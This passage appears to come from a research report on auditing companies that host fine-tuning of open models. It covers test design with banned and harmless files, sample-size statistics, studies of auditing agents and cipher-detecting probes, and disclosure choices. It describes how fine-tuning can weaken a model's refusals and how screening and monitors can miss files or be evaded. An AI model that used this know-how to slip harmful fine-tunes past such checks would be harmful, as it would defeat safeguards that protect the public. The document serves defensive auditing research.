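| Upload | Accepted or rejected, with the exact message | Format errors; hosts such as Fireworks AI that never receive a whole file |
| Training | Completed, stopped by the host, or crashed | Crashes that look like rejections |
| Deployment | Whether the customer can prompt or download the model, and whether the host blocks any prompts or answers | A safety test that runs late, or only on the final checkpoint |
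| Account review | Any warning, question, suspension or closure within 30 days | Closure for unpaid bills or a suspicious payment card |

Waiting matters because some checks are slow. YouTube rejected half of the ads in the 2022 test within a day and the rest over the next few days. Facebook suspended one of the testers' accounts only after they had deleted the ads.

*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a comparison of companies that run open models, includes a checklist of details to publish with each measurement. Several would be useful in a comparative audit, including the dates, the exact model version, whether the request was completed and whether it was a retry. The person who classifies ambiguous outcomes shouldn't know which group a file came from.

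Even a complete record doesn't show why a host accepted a file. Edison and colleagues couldn't tell whether most manufacturers had missed the controlled DNA or had detected it and shipped it anyway. Several members of the industry group later said they had detected it but shipped it because the pieces were legal. After a fine-tuning audit, the auditor should therefore ask each host whether it flagged any of the files it accepted.

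### What 20 files can prove

Suppose a host refuses none of the 20 banned files. It may have no screening, or it may refuse a small share of such files and have missed these. If its true refusal rate is q, the chance of seeing no refusals is (1 − q)²⁰. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

The host could therefore still refuse up to about 14% of such files. Lowering the bound to 5% would take 59 files without a refusal, and lowering it to 1% would take 299.

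Now suppose that one host refuses ten of the 20 files and another refuses two. Fisher's exact test takes the total of 12 refusals as given and calculates how often chance alone would divide them at least this unevenly:

p = 2 × [C(20,10)·C(20,2) + C(20,11)·C(20,1) + C(20,12)·C(20,0)] / C(40,12) ≈ 0.014

C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k files from n, and the factor of 2 accounts for the possibility that the second host refuses more. A split this uneven would occur by chance about once in 70 audits, so the hosts probably differ. The size of the difference is far less certain, because the 95% confidence intervals for their refusal rates run from 27% to 73% and from 1% to 32%. If the first host had refused only six files, p would be 0.24, and the audit would provide no real evidence of a difference.

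Comparing many hosts raises the risk of finding a difference by chance. Four hosts make six pairs, so the Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by six, giving 0.0083. A p-value of 0.014 would no longer be significant, but a difference of 11 refusals to two would be (p ≈ 0.006).

Fisher's test also treats the two sets of files as unrelated, although both hosts received the same files. McNemar's test accounts for this by comparing only the files on which the hosts disagreed. If the second host's two refusals were among the first host's ten, the hosts disagreed on eight files, all refused only by the first host, and p is 0.008. If the hosts refused entirely different files, the disagreements split ten to two, and p is 0.039. The auditor should choose the test in advance and publish the results for each file.

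These calculations assume 20 separate files. An auditor might be tempted to write one file of scam letters and make 20 variants by changing the names and prices, but a filter that misses the first will probably miss the others. Statisticians estimate how many independent files such a set is worth as follows:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of files, m is the number of variants of each original, and ρ is the correlation between the results for variants of the same original. If all 20 variants always get the same result, ρ is 1 and they count as a single file. If none are refused, the upper bound on the refusal rate is then 95% instead of 14%. With a correlation of 0.5, the 20 variants count as about two files, while five originals with four variants each count as eight. Repeated runs don't add independent files, but they show whether a host treats the same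 file consistently.

### Why harmless files belong in the test

A host could refuse all 20 banned files by refusing every upload. Suppose host A refuses 18 banned files and 16 harmless ones, while host B refuses 12 banned files and no harmless ones. An auditor who counted only banned files would rate host A as stricter, even though it shows little sign of being able to tell the two groups apart. Host A may distrust new accounts, or its upload system may be broken. Host B misses more banned files but clearly recognises some of them.

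The 2022 test of election ads shows how a lack of harmless controls can make a result hard to interpret. The testers skipped the identity check that Facebook requires for political ads, so Facebook could have rejected an ad for that reason rather than for being false. The testers don't describe submitting any truthful ads from the same accounts, which would have helped show why Facebook rejected the false ones.

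The best harmless control closely matches a banned file. For each file of requests answered with scam letters, the auditor could write another with the same requests, each answered with a refusal and advice on spotting scams. A filter that flags suspicious words would probably reject both files, whereas one that evaluates the answers should reject only the file with the scam letters.

Twenty harmless files are enough to expose a very poor check but not to show that a check is good. If a host accepts all 20, its false positive rate could still be as high as 14%. *KBF* (2026), which tests whether companies that resell access to language models secretly substitute cheaper ones, has the same problem. Its method caught all 155 substitutions, which is strong evidence that it can detect them. It also raised no false alarms when comparing a model with itself, but with only 16 such comparisons, its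 false alarm rate could still be as high as 17%.

Meta objected that the 2022 test used "a very small sample of ads". Twenty ads are too few to estimate Facebook's overall approval rate well, but the gap between TikTok and YouTube, 18 approvals to none, is far too large to be due to chance.

### Two studies of detection

The October 2025 study by Egler and colleagues shows how much a result can depend on a few harmless controls. Their auditing agent raised an alarm in 90 of 160 audits of harmful models, a detection rate of 56.2%. Those audits covered only eight models, so they are far from 160 independent tests.

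The agent gave each model a risk score from 0 to 10, and the researchers chose the cut-off afterwards. Their 1% false positive rate came from a single false alarm, and a cut-off that avoided it would have lowered the detection rate to 6.2%. In another version, a second agent reviewed ten audits before giving its own score. This version detected 49.4% of harmful models without any false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools.

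It was also hard to say which models were harmless. Egler and colleagues trained one of the five models they classed as harmless on Kashmiri text, and it sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests. Flagging that model was a false positive if "harmless" describes the customer's data, but arguably not if it describes the finished model. A live audit should therefore report separate false positives for screening the data and for evaluating the tuned model.

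*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (August 2025) tests ways of detecting harmful requests written in cipher. Its main method is a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity as the model processes a prompt. Across seven ciphers, the probe was right 99.4% of the time on average and 96.8% in the worst case. OpenAI's public moderation tool caught almost none of the same prompts. On models fine-tuned for harmless tasks, such as general questions and protein research, the probe was right at least 99.6% of the time.

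The 99.4% and 56.2% figures measure different things. The probe judges single prompts while a model is in use, whereas the auditing agent judges a whole tuning job before the customer gets the model. At 99.6% accuracy, a host that handles a million prompts a day would face thousands of errors daily.

The August study has a stronger test design in one respect, because the researchers tested the probe on some codes that they had kept out of its training. The 96.8% result came from one of these codes. A fine-tuning audit could similarly keep half of its files secret for the next round, so that hosts can't adjust their filters to pass. The researchers did not test the probe against attackers who try to evade it.

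### Cancelling jobs and deleting models

Training on scam letters can also weaken a model's refusals of much more dangerous requests, so even a low-hazard file can produce a risky model. The auditor can reduce this risk by cancelling each banned job in the first run as soon as training starts. By then, the host has usually had a chance to screen the file. In the second run, the auditor lets the jobs finish, because cancelling them would make it impossible to see whether the host tests the tuned model.

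The auditor should send the finished models only harmless prompts and requests for more scam letters, and should never download the weights. After a week, the auditor should delete the models, checkpoints and training files but keep the accounts open until the 30-day review ends. If a host keeps copies for longer, as Fireworks AI does with checkpoints, the auditor should ask it to delete them.

An ethics board should review the plan, although its usual remit may not cover the main risks. New York University's board decided that the 2022 ad test was not human-subjects research. A board might decide the same about a fine-tuning audit, but the audit could still waste the time of a host's employees or produce a model that someone misuses. The auditor should also ask a security specialist to review those risks.

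### Telling the hosts and the public

The auditor could publish the method before the test. After the test, each host would receive its own results in private, with time to reply and fix any faults. The auditor would then retest the hosts and publish their names, scores and replies. The banned files would stay private so that the auditor could reuse them.

Edison and colleagues waited more than 90 days after notifying the DNA manufacturers before publishing. Their experience suggests private warnings may not be enough. When they retested eight U.S. manufacturers several weeks after law enforcement was due to have spoken to them, all eight shipped the DNA again. After Global Witness told Facebook about its failures in Brazil, 20% to 50% of the ads still got through in new tests.

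Gao and colleagues gave the providers no advance notice, and none saw the work before its release. This was reasonable because the study had found differences in quality, not a weakness that criminals could exploit. It also protected the study's independence. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, one of the companies tested. Every Together AI service passed. An auditor with such a tie should disclose it too and let someone else classify that company's results.

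EBRC chose to leave companies' names out of the report on its DNA tests. Anonymity in a fine-tuning audit may persuade hosts to cooperate, and it avoids giving attackers a list of easy targets. But customers can't use anonymous results to choose a host, and a host that performs badly has less reason to improve.

### Covert, announced and regulator-run audits

In a covert audit, the auditor submits the files through ordinary accounts, and the host doesn't know it is being tested. In an announced audit, the host agrees to run the files and report its decisions. A regulator could run either kind of audit and could also demand internal records. The table draws partly on EBRC's comparison of ways to test DNA companies.

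| Type | What it can show | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Covert | How the host treats ordinary customers, including account review | May break the host's terms; accounts are hard to set up; the auditor can't see why a file passed |
| Announced | Whether the host's classifier can recognise the files; false positives in a large sample | The host can prepare; it may not use the same settings for customers |
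| Regulator-run | Internal thresholds, past decisions and appeals, if the law gives access | Slow and costly; depends on honest records; the public may see little |

Hosts have an incentive to behave better when they know they are being watched. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore lists resistance to evasion by providers as one of three requirements for a good audit, along with accuracy and a small number of queries. Covert audits handle this problem best, as long as the host doesn't recognise the auditor's accounts.

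Announced audits are better for measuring false positives. A host could run 300 harmless files through its classifier without training any models, which would keep costs low and avoid most of the legal difficulties. The auditor would need to see the result for each file, because the host could otherwise misreport them.

Regulators could learn the most, but they may not test hosts for a long time. In October 2023, a U.S. executive order required the Department of Homeland Security to develop stress tests for DNA screening. The department had not produced them when President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, according to Epstein and colleagues. The EU's AI Office already has the power to test models, but that power generally doesn't cover open-weight hosts.

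An auditor could run an announced test and then a covert one. Suppose a host caught 18 of 20 banned files in the announced test but only 2 of 20 similar files in the covert one. Its classifier can evidently detect such files, so the host most likely either doesn't run it on ordinary customers' files or uses a looser threshold for them.
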